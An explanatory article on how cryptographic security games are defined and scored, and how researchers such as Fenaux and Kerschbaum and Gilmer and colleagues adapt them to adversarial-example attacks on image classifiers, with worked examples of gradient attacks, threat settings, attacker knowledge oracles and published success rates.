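# Security games for adversarial attacks and defences: how they are defined and how each side's success is scored

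## What a security game is, and what an attack on a classifier is

A security game is a procedure in which an adversary with stated powers interacts with a system and a fixed rule determines whether the adversary has won. Cryptographers use these games to define security. An encryption or signature method counts as secure if no efficient adversary wins its game noticeably more often than luck would allow. Since 2018, machine learning researchers have tried to use similar games to describe attacks on classifiers, which are programs that assign each input one label from a list. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) gives the most explicit game of this kind, for image classifiers.

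### The parts of a game

*Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) describes a game as an exchange between two programs that both make random choices. One is the adversary, which in cryptography is always an algorithm. The other is the challenger, which runs the system as specified. A definition of security needs an event (the adversary wins) and a target probability, typically 0 or 1/2. The system is secure if the probability of the event is very close to the target for every efficient adversary.

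*Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, divides a game into stages. In the setup, the challenger generates the keys and hands over the public ones. The adversary then makes queries, usually to an oracle, which answers only one kind of request, such as "encrypt this message". Next, the adversary attempts a task that ought to be infeasible and outputs an answer, which a yes-or-no winning rule scores as 1 or 0. The game is a probability experiment, used to study how often the adversary wins over all the random choices in it. Keeler and Smyth warn beginners against reading the listing as a procedure to execute.

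### Guessing which message

The standard game for encryption, in Shoup's version, runs as follows.

1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key, with which anyone can encrypt.
2. The adversary picks two messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin *b*, encrypts *m*_b, and hands over the resulting ciphertext.
4. The adversary outputs a guess at *b* and wins if the guess is right.

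A program that ignores the ciphertext and guesses wins half the time, so a winning rate of 50% is worth nothing. Cryptographers therefore report the advantage, the distance between the winning rate and 1/2. An adversary that wins 75% of its games has an advantage of 0.25, and one that always wins has 0.5. An adversary that wins only 10% has an advantage of 0.4, because anyone could reverse its answers and win 90%. (Some texts use a scale on which all these figures double; Karpman (2023), in *Definitions*, a set of lecture slides, is one of them.)

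The game rules out ciphers that encrypt without randomness, since they always give the same ciphertext for the same message and key. The adversary could encrypt *m*₀ itself, compare the result with the challenger's ciphertext, and win every time. In Keeler and Smyth's voting example, anyone could use such a cipher to encrypt each candidate's name and match the results against the voters' encrypted votes.

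### Forging a signature

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, described the attack that the standard forgery game formalises. The adversary receives the public key and may then ask for signatures on messages it chooses, including messages chosen after seeing earlier signatures. It wins if it outputs a message it never asked to have signed, together with a signature that passes the check.

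Without the condition on newness the game would be trivial, since the adversary could hand back a signature it had just received. Goldwasser and her co-authors compare this to passing around an authentic handwritten signature, which nobody would call forgery. The message itself may be nonsense. (They also grade forgeries by how much control the forger has over the message, a grading with a parallel in the goals of attacks on classifiers.)

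An adversary can win this game against the plain RSA signature scheme. The signature on a product of two messages is the product of their signatures, so the adversary can request signatures on two messages and multiply the signatures to forge one on the product. For example, suppose a toy public key has modulus 33 and exponent 3, so a signature is valid if its cube leaves the message as the remainder when divided by 33. The signatures on 2 and 3 are 29 and 9. Their product, 261, leaves remainder 30, which is a valid signature on 6, a message the signer never signed.

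The score here is the adversary's probability of winning, without subtracting one half, because a random string almost never passes as a signature. Karpman calls this a search game, in which the adversary must find something that passes a check, as opposed to a decision game, in which it must tell two situations apart. *Computation on Encrypted Data using Data Flow Authentication* (Fischer, Fuhry, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2017) uses both kinds of game for a single encryption scheme and defines advantage in both as the probability of winning minus the probability of winning trivially. That means subtracting 1/2 in the guessing game and nothing in the forgery game.

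An attack on a classifier resembles forgery because the attacker must produce an input with certain properties, rather than guess a hidden coin flip. Unlike in forgery, the trivial success rate can be well above zero, because classifiers get some ordinary photographs wrong even with no attacker present. Scoring has to account for this difference.

### Negligible chances and reductions

No real cipher reaches the targets of 0 and 1/2 exactly, because an adversary always has some chance of guessing the key. The definitions allow for this with a security parameter, an integer *k* that grows with the strength of the system and is typically the length of the key. An adversary is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in *k*. A probability is negligible if, for large enough *k*, it falls below the inverse of every polynomial in *k*.

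The function 2^(−*k*) is negligible, but 1/*k*³ is not. They are nearly equal at *k* = 10 (1/1024 and 1/1000), but at *k* = 128, 1/*k*³ is still about one in two million, while 2^(−128) is about 3 in 10³⁹. The boundary is set at polynomials because an efficient adversary can repeat its attack polynomially many times. If it wins with probability 1/*k*³, it can try *k*³ times and expect a win, whereas a negligible chance stays negligible after any polynomial number of attempts. Goldwasser and her co-authors therefore count a forger as successful once its chance reaches one over some polynomial in *k*.

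Small parameters give no protection. Keeler and Smyth illustrate ElGamal encryption, a widely used public-key method, with the modulus 23 and the private key 6, and an adversary could find that key by trying at most 22 values. For a much larger parameter, Karpman calculates the power needed to run a function 2^128 times in 34 years. Using fast machines that draw 1,000 watts each, it would take about 280 million gigawatts of continuous power, the output of some 34 million nuclear power stations with five reactors each. He cautions that a 128-bit parameter does not guarantee that breaking the system takes 2^128 steps, because there may be a shortcut.

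To argue that no efficient adversary can win a game, cryptographers use a reduction. They suppose that such an adversary, A, exists, and they build a second program, B, to solve a problem that is widely believed to be hard. B plays the challenger and answers A's queries so that A behaves as it would in the real game. When A wins, B converts the winning output into a solution to the hard problem. If the problem really is hard, A cannot exist, so the conclusion is only as well supported as the belief that the problem is hard.

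Goldwasser and her co-authors recount an early case, a signature scheme by Michael Rabin. The public key is a number *n*, the product of two large primes, and a signature on a message *M* is a square root of *M* modulo *n*, meaning a number whose square leaves remainder *M* when divided by *n*. Suppose that A can sign any message B gives it. B picks a random *x* and asks A to sign the remainder of *x*² modulo *n*. A returns a square root *y*. A's answer cannot depend on which root B started from, so with probability 1/2 *y* is neither *x* nor *n* − *x*. Then the greatest common divisor of *x* + *y* and *n* is one of the two primes. With *n* = 77 and *x* = 10, the message is 23. If A answers 45, then 10 + 45 = 55 shares the factor 11 with 77, and B has factored *n*. Forging signatures on prescribed messages is therefore as hard as factoring.

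Rabin noticed that the same trick works on the honest signer. An adversary who can choose the messages asks for a signature on *x*², uses it to factor *n*, and so obtains the secret key. His scheme's security therefore depends on which queries the game permits. If factoring is hard, the scheme withstands an adversary who only sees signatures on messages that other people chose, but not one who chooses the messages.

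Reductions also work for guessing games. ElGamal hides a message by multiplying it by a masking number, and its security depends on the assumption that no efficient program can tell a genuine mask from a random number. In Shoup's proof, B receives either a genuine mask or a random number, uses it to mask one of A's two messages, chosen by a coin flip, and outputs 1 if A guesses which message was chosen. A is playing the real game if the mask is genuine, but is right exactly half the time if it is random, because the ciphertext then contains no information about the message. The difference between A's success rates in the two cases is A's advantage, so any noticeable advantage for A gives B an equal advantage in telling genuine masks from random numbers.

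### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and outputs a label such as "panda". The correct label is called the ground truth. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They computed the change by maximising the network's error. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on a different part of the data.

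The image that most people in the field would think of is a panda. In the version that the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network labels a photograph "panda", and after the addition of an unnoticeable pattern it labels the photograph "gibbon". The recipe, the fast gradient sign method, fits on one line:

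x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, and *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on this image. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for each number in the image, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. The formula keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every number by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a brightness of 120 becomes 112 or 128. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute rates. Because a colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, the effects of many small changes add up.

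*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example in this usual sense as a natural-looking input made from a real one by a small, well-chosen perturbation. "Small" needs a measure and a limit. The formula above limits the largest change to any single number (the ℓ∞ norm). Other attacks limit the number of pixels that change (ℓ₀) or the straight-line distance between the two images (ℓ₂). The limit also varies with the type of image. For projected gradient descent, a well-known attack that repeats the gradient step many times, Fenaux and Kerschbaum record a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for handwritten digits and of 8/255, roughly 0.03, for small colour photographs. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that a larger limit, ε, makes an error more likely but also makes the change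 easier for a person to see.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum use a wider definition, in which an adversarial example is any input crafted to make a learned model answer incorrectly, whether or not it began as a real picture. Only this wider definition covers an experiment in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that started from random noise and nudged it towards a chosen class of object. One nudge always made the network classify the noise as a frog or a truck when that was the chosen class. For aeroplanes, the hardest of the ten classes, one nudge worked in 24.7% of attempts.

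### Why attack researchers wanted a game

By the early 2020s there were many such attacks, and it was hard to tell which were better. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, most of them recent, and chose twenty to study more closely. Among these they tried to rank four attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four attacks create their images using a surrogate, a model the attacker holds, hoping that the images will also fool the target. The table gives the figures available to them.

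| Attack | Permitted change | Target models | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | at most 10/256 per pixel value | five | 93.48% |
| ATA | 1,024 pixels, altered without limit | three | 79.65% |
| LGV | largest change per pixel value, limit not stated | three | 72.4% |
| SSAH | at most 8/256 per pixel value | one | 19.14% |

BIA, ATA and LGV give the attacker the same information, but their results do not clearly show which method is better. ATA and LGV have no target model in common. BIA and LGV share three, and on one of them, Inception-v3, BIA succeeds 85.76% of the time and LGV 45.4%. Without LGV's limit, nobody can tell how much of this gap is due to a looser constraint. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suspect that BIA is the better algorithm and that the unequal limits also contribute to the gap.

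In most of the surrogate attacks, the attacker trains the surrogate with the procedure the defender used to train the target. The survey found that researchers took access to this procedure for granted and left it out of their description of the attacker. Several papers also omitted the target's error rate on unaltered images, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum had to take a rate from another paper and mark the result as unreliable.

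Cryptographers had a similar problem with signature schemes. In 1988, Goldwasser and her co-authors complained that people called these schemes "secure" without specifying against what kind of attack, and they found it unsurprising that unforeseen attacks later broke some of them. They fixed in advance what the attacker may ask for and what counts as a break. A game for adversarial examples also requires an attack paper to state what the attacker holds, how far the input may change and which wrong answers count. It cannot make a limit of 10/256 comparable with 1,024 rewritten pixels, because that would also require researchers to test on common settings. Of the papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared, only two used an existing evaluation framework, the public benchmark RobustBench.

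## The adversarial example game, move by move

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked researchers to state exactly what their attackers may do. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, often without stating them. The attacker receives a randomly drawn image, may change it by at most ε in some norm, and succeeds if the model gets the changed image wrong. Many of these papers cited security as their motive but almost never discussed a real system that somebody would attack in this way.

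In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture from the same summer, Goodfellow (2018) said that a game must specify the actions available to the attacker and the defender, and a loss function for each player. The defender usually names a class, though a game can also let it report a confidence or refuse to answer. The attacker's actions are harder to define, and Gilmer and colleagues spent most of their effort on them.

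### Five settings for what the attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by whether they must start from an image they did not choose, and by what the submitted input must look like or do. This gave five settings, and they looked for a real system to match each one.

In the *indistinguishable perturbation* setting, the attacker receives a random image and must return a version that a person cannot tell from the original. This setting is the closest match to the rules in most papers, and the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example. The attacker doesn't need to be subtle in the usual example, a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A licence plate fits the setting better, because a driver who wants to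 defeat traffic cameras would still like the plate to look normal to the police. But people can review the camera's photographs, so the driver would do better with a spray meant to overexpose the plate, which would defeat the reviewers too.

A *content-preserving perturbation* is allowed to be obvious as long as the content survives. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the copyrighted original. The pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with these changes if they can still follow the fight.

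In the *non-suspicious input* game, the attacker has no starting image and may submit anything that a person would take for real. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a building that bans a group of people. Cameras compare every face with a list, and guards watch for odd behaviour but don't know the banned faces. Any member of the group may try to enter in any disguise that passes for an ordinary, mostly uncovered face.

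A *content-constrained input* must carry a certain payload, but the attacker can choose everything else about it. For example, spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run. Spammers who put their text into pictures make the whole picture from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

With an *unconstrained input*, the attacker can give the model any input at all. For example, a thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold any object up to the camera, because nobody else is watching.

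The choice of setting can reverse a result. In 2018 the best defence for handwritten digits had survived many attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it under the content-preserving rule. They changed the background without limit but left alone every pixel within two steps of the pen stroke. The digits stayed legible, and the model was not robust on any of them. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also worked, finding an error after a median of six tries without any knowledge of the model.

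### What each side brings and in what order they move

Fenaux and Kerschbaum wanted one game that could cover all five settings, so they made the distinguisher D the only component that changes between them. D takes an input and is meant to output 1 if the input is adversarial and 0 if it is benign.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game is closer to a cryptographic game than an earlier one they cite. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) describes a min-max contest between a classifier and a generator of attacks, in which the generator looks for examples that transfer to a whole class of models. That is a game in the game-theory sense, a two-player optimisation problem. Fenaux and Kerschbaum instead define a sequence of moves that ends in a 1 if the attacker wins and a 0 if it loses.

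| Side | Component | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | O | holds the attacker's knowledge, as a set of information oracles that each hand over one specified item |
| Attacker | AdvGen | turns that knowledge into a candidate input |
| Attacker | Evaluate | scores the model's answer, for an untargeted or a targeted attack |
| Defender | D | flags inputs that look adversarial |
| Defender | Train | produces the model |
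| Defender | Classify | runs the model, with any defence that operates at the time of use |

The game then runs as follows.

1. The defender trains a model M.
2. The attacker takes from its knowledge a copy of the distinguisher, D′. By default D′ is the same as D, but an attacker who knows less about D has a D′ that differs from it.
3. The attacker runs AdvGen, which outputs a candidate x′ and a label y′ that is supposed to be the correct label of x′. The attacker tests the candidate on D′ and tries again if D′ outputs 1. It stops when a candidate passes or when AdvGen begins to repeat itself.
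4. If no candidate has passed, the game returns 0. Otherwise the attacker sends x′, without the label, to the defender.
5. The defender applies D to x′. If D outputs 1, the defender sends back an empty answer and the game returns 0.
6. If D outputs 0, the defender runs Classify and sends back the predicted label r.
7. The evaluation rule compares r with the correct label, or with the target label in a targeted attack, and returns 1 or 0.

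To win, the attacker must get past D and cause the right kind of error. It can privately discard any number of candidates without penalty, but it sends the defender only one.

Step 3 of the published listing contains a small error. It adds each new candidate to the list of those already tried, and then continues only if the candidate is not on the list, so the loop always stops after one attempt. If the candidate's index is taken literally, there is a different problem, because the listing increases the index first and then refers to a candidate that does not exist yet. The listing is clearly meant to check for repeats before adding the candidate to the list, and doing so fixes the error.

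A larger difference from cryptography is that this game has no challenger like the one in Keeler and Smyth's games. The defender runs the system, and the attacker's half of the listing contains both the scoring and the program that makes the attack.

### One run with a small photograph

To give other researchers a template, Fenaux and Kerschbaum fill in the components for projected gradient descent, the attack that repeats the gradient step many times. One of their two datasets is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

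In this example D checks that no pixel value has moved by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker knows this limit, so D′ = D. The defender uses adversarial training, which means that it trains the model on attacked images. Because that defence is already in the model, Classify only has to run M. The attack is untargeted, and the attacker knows the model's parameters θ and its loss function L, which it needs to compute gradients. AdvGen starts from a photograph *x* with correct label *y* and repeats this step:

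xⁱ⁺¹ = Π( xⁱ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xⁱ, y)) )

The step size α sets how far each pixel value moves in each step. The projection Π moves any value past the limit back to the nearest permitted value. After a chosen number of steps, AdvGen outputs the current image.

Suppose α is 2 and the attack takes ten steps. If the gradient stays positive, a pixel value of 120 rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stays there, because the attack can't move a value more than 8 from where it began. A value of 252 rises to 254 and then to 255, the top of the scale. A value of 60 might fall to 58 and 56 and then rise again to 58, because the attack recomputes the gradient at every step and its sign can change as the rest of the image changes. Each step updates all 3,072 values in the photograph together.

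The attacker tests the finished image on D′, which finds no change larger than 8 and outputs 0. The attacker then sends the image, and D also outputs 0. The evaluation rule compares M's output with "frog". The game returns 1 if M outputs "deer" but 0 if it outputs "frog", even though D did not detect the attack.

In this run, the projection keeps the image within the limit, so neither D′ nor D flags it and the loop in step 3 runs once. The game then reduces to the procedure that Gilmer and colleagues had found in more than fifty papers, which is to change the image within a norm limit and see whether the model errs. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison of published attacks also stays within this setting. The extra moves matter when the attacker is less well informed. For example, an attacker who wrongly believed that the limit was 10 would produce images that pass D′ but fail D, and would lose.

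The limit of 8 is for pixel values from 0 to 255, but the published program clips pixel values to between 0 and 1. Anyone who copies the template should therefore use a limit of 8/255, because a limit of 8 would permit any image.

### Indistinguishability and stealth

The game judges one image at a time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also give two definitions that compare whole collections. Let A be the set of all adversarial examples and B the set of all benign inputs, with *n* inputs in the two sets together. They define

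ζ(n) = | Pr[D(x) = 1 for x drawn from A] − Pr[D(x) = 1 for x drawn from B] |

If D flags 40% of adversarial inputs and 10% of benign ones, ζ is 0.3. An input is *indistinguishable* if ζ(n) = 0. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider this too strict in practice because *n* is so large, and they offer it as a target for the field. For practical use, they call an input *stealthy* if ζ(n) is in O(log(n)/n), meaning ζ(n) stays below some constant times log(n)/n as *n* grows.

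ζ depends only on the two sets and on D, even though both definitions are worded as properties of an input. A photograph with a bright green square pasted on it would count as stealthy if the rest of its set passed. A stealthy attacker can also still lose games. If D flags 10% of both sets, ζ is 0, but the attacker loses a tenth of its games because D flags its inputs.

The difference in the formula resembles the advantage in an encryption game, except that here the defender is the distinguisher and the attacker wants it to fail. More importantly, Fenaux and Kerschbaum's definitions concern one fixed distinguisher D, whereas a cipher has to defeat every efficient adversary. If D always outputs 0, or flips a coin, then ζ is 0 and every attack counts as indistinguishable.

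The distance test in the CIFAR-10 example is hardly better, because "indistinguishable" then means only that the attack stayed within its own limit. A benign photograph is at distance 0 from itself, and projected gradient descent never exceeds the limit, so D outputs 0 on both sets and ζ is 0. This would be true even with a limit of 255, which lets the attacker replace the entire photograph.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum want D to be human-like, with the abilities of a person or a deployed detection system, and they treat norms as approximations of such a D. Gilmer and colleagues had already argued that norms approximate human vision poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Images at the same straight-line distance from an original can range from nearly identical to obviously degraded.

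The cryptographic definition, which requires every efficient distinguisher to fail, is too strict here because hardly any known attack would meet it. If the benign set is a published test set, a program that stores those photographs can flag everything else. Even without such a list, Gilmer and colleagues point out, an attack method that ignores the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed distribution, which a defender with samples of them could easily learn to detect. A usable definition has to be less strict and name the distinguishers it covers, such as people who see each image for five seconds, or all detectors of a given size trained on a given number of examples. For human observers, it should also specify the viewing time, because people notice more when they have longer to look and a reason to look for differences.

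The bound of log(n)/n is also a problem because it is not negligible. It is larger than 1/n once *n* reaches 3, so it stays above 1/n². At *n* = 1,000,000, it is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, while 1/n² is 10⁻¹².

A more serious difficulty is that *n* only counts inputs, whereas raising a cipher's security parameter makes the cipher stronger. Adding photographs to a collection tightens the bound without making any attack harder to spot. For a single collection of fixed size, the O-notation sets no limit, because any number is below log(n)/n times a large enough constant.

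Setting the constant to 1 at least gives a bound that can be tested. With 10,000 benign and 10,000 altered photographs, *n* is 20,000 and the bound is just under 0.0005, so D may flag at most four more altered photographs than benign ones. If D flags about 5% of each set, chance alone will typically shift the difference between the two rates by about 0.003, six times the bound, so a test of this size could not establish stealth.

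Counting all possible inputs, as the definition literally requires, makes the problem worse. Within a limit of 8, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 levels, so a single photograph has up to 17^3072 permitted versions, or about 10^3780. If even a tiny share of these fool the model, log(n)/n is effectively zero, which is the requirement the definition was supposed to relax.

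The bound can be defended as negligible if image size is the security parameter, since by this count it shrinks exponentially with the number of pixel values. But nothing in the game makes an alteration harder to spot in a larger image, so increasing this parameter would not help the attacker avoid detection.

This can be fixed by stating a number instead of using a limit as *n* grows. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which defines security games for AI systems more generally, calls a system secure at level ε if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε. (Here ε is the tolerated advantage, not a pixel limit.) A claim of stealth could similarly be, for example, that no detector of a stated kind flags altered photographs more than two percentage points more often than benign ones, measured on 10,000 of each. Experimenters can try only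 some detectors of that kind, so a better one could still refute the claim, but it would be clear what counts as a refutation.

### A distance test without the original

In step 5 the defender gives D only the altered image. In the CIFAR-10 example, D is supposed to measure how far each pixel value has moved, which it cannot do without the original image. The attacker's copy, D′, can do this because in the listing it also receives the label and access to the original image. So D′ and D cannot be the same program, although the example sets them equal.

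How much this matters depends on the setting.

| Setting | What a checker needs to see |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | the original and the submitted input |
| Content-preserving perturbation | the original and the submitted input |
| Non-suspicious input | the submitted input |
| Content-constrained input | the submitted input and a description of the required content |
| Unconstrained input | nothing, since every input is allowed |

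The difficulty arises because D both limits what the attacker may submit and represents the defender's detection system. In practice, those limits and that system can be quite different. A defender who receives a photograph from a stranger usually has no unaltered version to compare it with. In the boxing example, the defender does have the original, but uses it to block streams that closely match it. The pirate keeps the picture watchable for the customers, so a D that flagged unwatchable streams would represent the audience rather than the defender.

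Goodfellow gives another reason for the limit, unrelated to detection. Researchers want to test a classifier on images that nobody has labelled, and they can assume that an image close enough to a labelled one has the same label. For this purpose, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class. He calls it a common misconception that the limit is meant to keep changes imperceptible. On his account, the experimenter uses the distance test to determine whether the correct label is known, so the test is part of scoring.

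*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) had already defined a game with a scorekeeper of this kind, modelled on cryptographic definitions. The attacker receives the limit ε, a set of benign images, a number N of attempts, and as much of the classifier's code as the threat model allows. It can query one oracle for the classifier's label on any input. To score a success, it submits an original image, an altered version and a target label to a second oracle, which checks that the classifier gives the altered version the target label and that the two images are within ε of each other. The attacker's final score is its number of successes divided by N.

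The scoring oracle accepts only one altered version of each original. Otherwise an attacker could find one success and raise the score by resubmitting it with a few pixels changed each time. The oracle is there to count successes, and Sharad and colleagues stress that it does not represent anything a real attacker can do.

Sharad and colleagues' rule for untargeted attacks needs a correction because it compares the classifier's label for the altered image with its label for the original, not with the correct label. If the classifier labels a truck as a car and the alteration changes the label to "truck", the attacker scores a point for correcting a mistake. The attacker can also score without altering the image, because the classifiers in their study add random noise to their input and can give the same image two different labels. Comparing the classifier's label with a stored correct label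 would stop rewarding corrections and would count an unaltered image only if the classifier mislabelled it.

Combining their scorekeeper with Fenaux and Kerschbaum's moves gives a game that works for attacks with a starting image.

1. The defender trains the model and gives a referee its classifier and its detector, if it has one.
2. The referee draws an image *x* with its correct label *y* and gives both to the attacker.
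3. The attacker prepares an altered image x′, with as much private testing as its knowledge allows, and submits it.
4. The referee compares x′ with *x* and returns 0 if the change is over the limit.
5. The referee runs the detector on x′ alone and returns 0 if the detector flags it.
6. The referee runs the classifier on x′ and compares the answer with *y*, or with the target label in a targeted attack.

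The distance test now receives both images, while the detector receives only what it would in use. Neither player applies the winning rule. In the CIFAR-10 example, the defender has no detector, so step 5 is skipped, and the limit of 8 is an explicit rule of the experiment. The protocol cannot establish whether 8 is a sensible limit, because that depends on the photographs and the people who view them.

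### Who knows the correct label

Even when the attacker alters a starting image, the referee has to assume that the alteration has not changed what the image shows. Goodfellow tested this assumption on handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. If distance means the largest change to any pixel, the two closest digits from different classes are 0.76 apart. With a limit of 0.3, an attacker therefore cannot turn one of these digits into another from a different class, and two attackers starting from digits of different classes cannot even reach the same image.

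Straight-line distance works much less well. By that measure, one image of a 4 is only 2.83 away from one image of a 9, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 and leaves it recognisable. A limit loose enough to allow that noise would also let the attacker turn the 4 into the 9, and the referee would then mark a classifier wrong for correctly answering "9".

Without a starting image, Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game has no independent source for the label, because the input oracle supplies a correct label only when it also supplies an image. The only other label, y′, comes from AdvGen, which belongs to the attacker. An attacker could therefore submit an ordinary photograph of a cat and label it "dog". Nothing in a genuine photograph should cause D to flag it, and D never receives the label. If the model classifies the image as "cat" and the evaluation rule uses y′, the labels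 don't match and the rule returns 1, so the attacker wins even though the model was right. Similarly, in a targeted attack, the attacker could name "frog" as the target and submit an ordinary picture of a frog. The worked example doesn't resolve the problem, because its AdvGen returns an image without a label.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum begin with a ground-truth function that assigns every input its true label. A referee could solve the problem by applying this function to whatever the attacker submits, but nobody can write it down for photographs. If they could, they would use it in place of the classifier. Goodfellow regards human labellers as perhaps the best available approximation in object recognition, though he adds that people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. Having them label every attack image is also slow and expensive, which is why he and others turned to starting images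 and norm limits.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* shows where such a judgement could fit into a game. In its games, a fixed condition on the input and the system's output determines whether the output is acceptable, so the attacker does not supply the correct answer. Another condition, on the record of the whole game, rules out trivial wins. For example, an attacker who can alter the training data gets no credit for teaching a model that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. A condition of this sort could also disqualify the attacker who declared a cat to be a dog, but somebody would still have to look at the photograph.

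The amount of labelling needed depends on the setting. For content-constrained inputs, the attacker can announce the required content in advance, so the labellers only have to say whether it is there. For malware, no labellers are needed, because the referee can run the program in isolation and see whether it does damage.

Unconstrained inputs raise a different problem, because many have no natural label. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's set of labels allows for an additional symbol, ⊥, which could stand for "none of these". If ⊥ is the correct label for random static, a classifier that must always choose one of ten objects would be wrong about every image of it. An attacker could then win every untargeted game by submitting static, unless D caught it. The test would be fair if the classifier could decline to choose. The problem does not arise with the stolen phone, because its classifier only has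 to decide whether it is looking at the owner. The correct answer for anything other than the owner's face is to stay locked, and the referee can apply this rule without identifying what the thief held up.

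## What the attacker knows and who moves first

In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game, a component called O holds everything the attacker knows. Most attack papers describe this knowledge with a single label. In a *white-box* attack the attacker has the model's parameters, while in a *black-box* attack it can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. These labels omit much of what the attacker may know. For example, the original paper on projected gradient descent calls one of its attacks black-box because the attacker works on an independently trained copy of the network. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's list of what that attacker needs includes the target's architecture, training data and training procedure.

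### Information oracles

An information oracle is a formal device that takes a query and returns one specified kind of information. It can also record, for example, how many queries the attacker has left. Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort these oracles into four categories.

| Category | What an oracle in this category may return |
|---|---|
| Model | the parameters; the architecture, or a list of possible architectures; the model's score for every label on a submitted input; only the label with the highest score |
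| Data | the training data; other data from the same distribution; data from elsewhere |
| Training | the exact training procedure, or one fact about it, such as the loss function |
| Defence | the defence method and its settings; the method and a list of possible settings; a list of possible defences |

The last category covers any protection the defender adds on top of the distinguisher D, such as a step that cleans each image before it reaches the model.

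An attack paper can state its assumptions as a list. For example, an attacker who uses a surrogate might have the training data, the training procedure and a list of possible architectures, but no access to the target's parameters, scores or labels.

### When one oracle dominates another

Oracle A dominates oracle B if an efficient program can turn A's answer into B's answer for every input. The model's parameters dominate its scores, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model. Scores dominate labels, because the predicted label is the one with the highest score. If a model gives a photograph 0.55 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.05 for "frog", the label is "cat".

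Labels do not dominate scores. To prove this, Fenaux and Kerschbaum imagine two models that give identical scores on every image except one. On that image, one model might give "cat" 0.55 and the other 0.90. Both models answer "cat", so no number of label queries can tell them apart, and no program can recover the scores from the labels. The missing information is useful to an attacker. If a small change to the image lowers the score for "cat" from 0.55 to 0.50, an attacker who sees scores knows that the change helped, while one who sees only labels gets "cat" both times.

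Scores do not dominate parameters either. An attacker who makes enough queries to a linear model can solve a system of equations for its parameters, but with a nonlinear model, infinitely many parameter settings may fit any finite set of scores. The attacker can still build an approximate copy, which may be enough to find an image that fools the target. Domination therefore ranks attackers by what they can compute exactly, which is only loosely related to how often they succeed.

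Some pairs of oracles can't be ranked. For example, an attacker can't compute the scores from the architecture alone, or the architecture from the scores. An attacker who has both has a combined oracle that dominates either one alone.

A shorter list of possibilities dominates a longer one that contains it. For example, knowing that the target has one of three architectures tells the attacker more than knowing that it has one of ten that include those three. But the published rule applies to sets of any kind, including sets of training images. Taken literally, it ranks an attacker with half the training images above an attacker with all of them. Restricting the rule to sets of alternatives, of which exactly one is correct, would remove the problem.

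An attacker who sees scores can run any attack that needs only labels by ignoring the scores, so the best possible attack with scores succeeds at least as often as the best possible attack with labels alone. Published attacks that use scores may still succeed less often than published attacks that use only labels.

### Success rates by information held

Fenaux and Kerschbaum used these categories to compare untargeted attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The attacks came from twenty papers they had selected for quality and relevance. None of the 83 papers in their wider survey gave the attacker any information about the defence, so the category for such attackers was empty. The highest average success rates on undefended ImageNet models at each level of access were as follows.

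| Access to the target model | Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | BIA | 93.48% |
| labels | MASSA | 99.49% |
| scores | Pixle | 98.5% |
| parameters | ATA | 100% |

The attacker in the first row has the training data, the training procedure and a list of possible architectures. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that attacks without access to the target may be easier than researchers had thought, and that an attacker who can query an undefended model can bring its accuracy close to zero.

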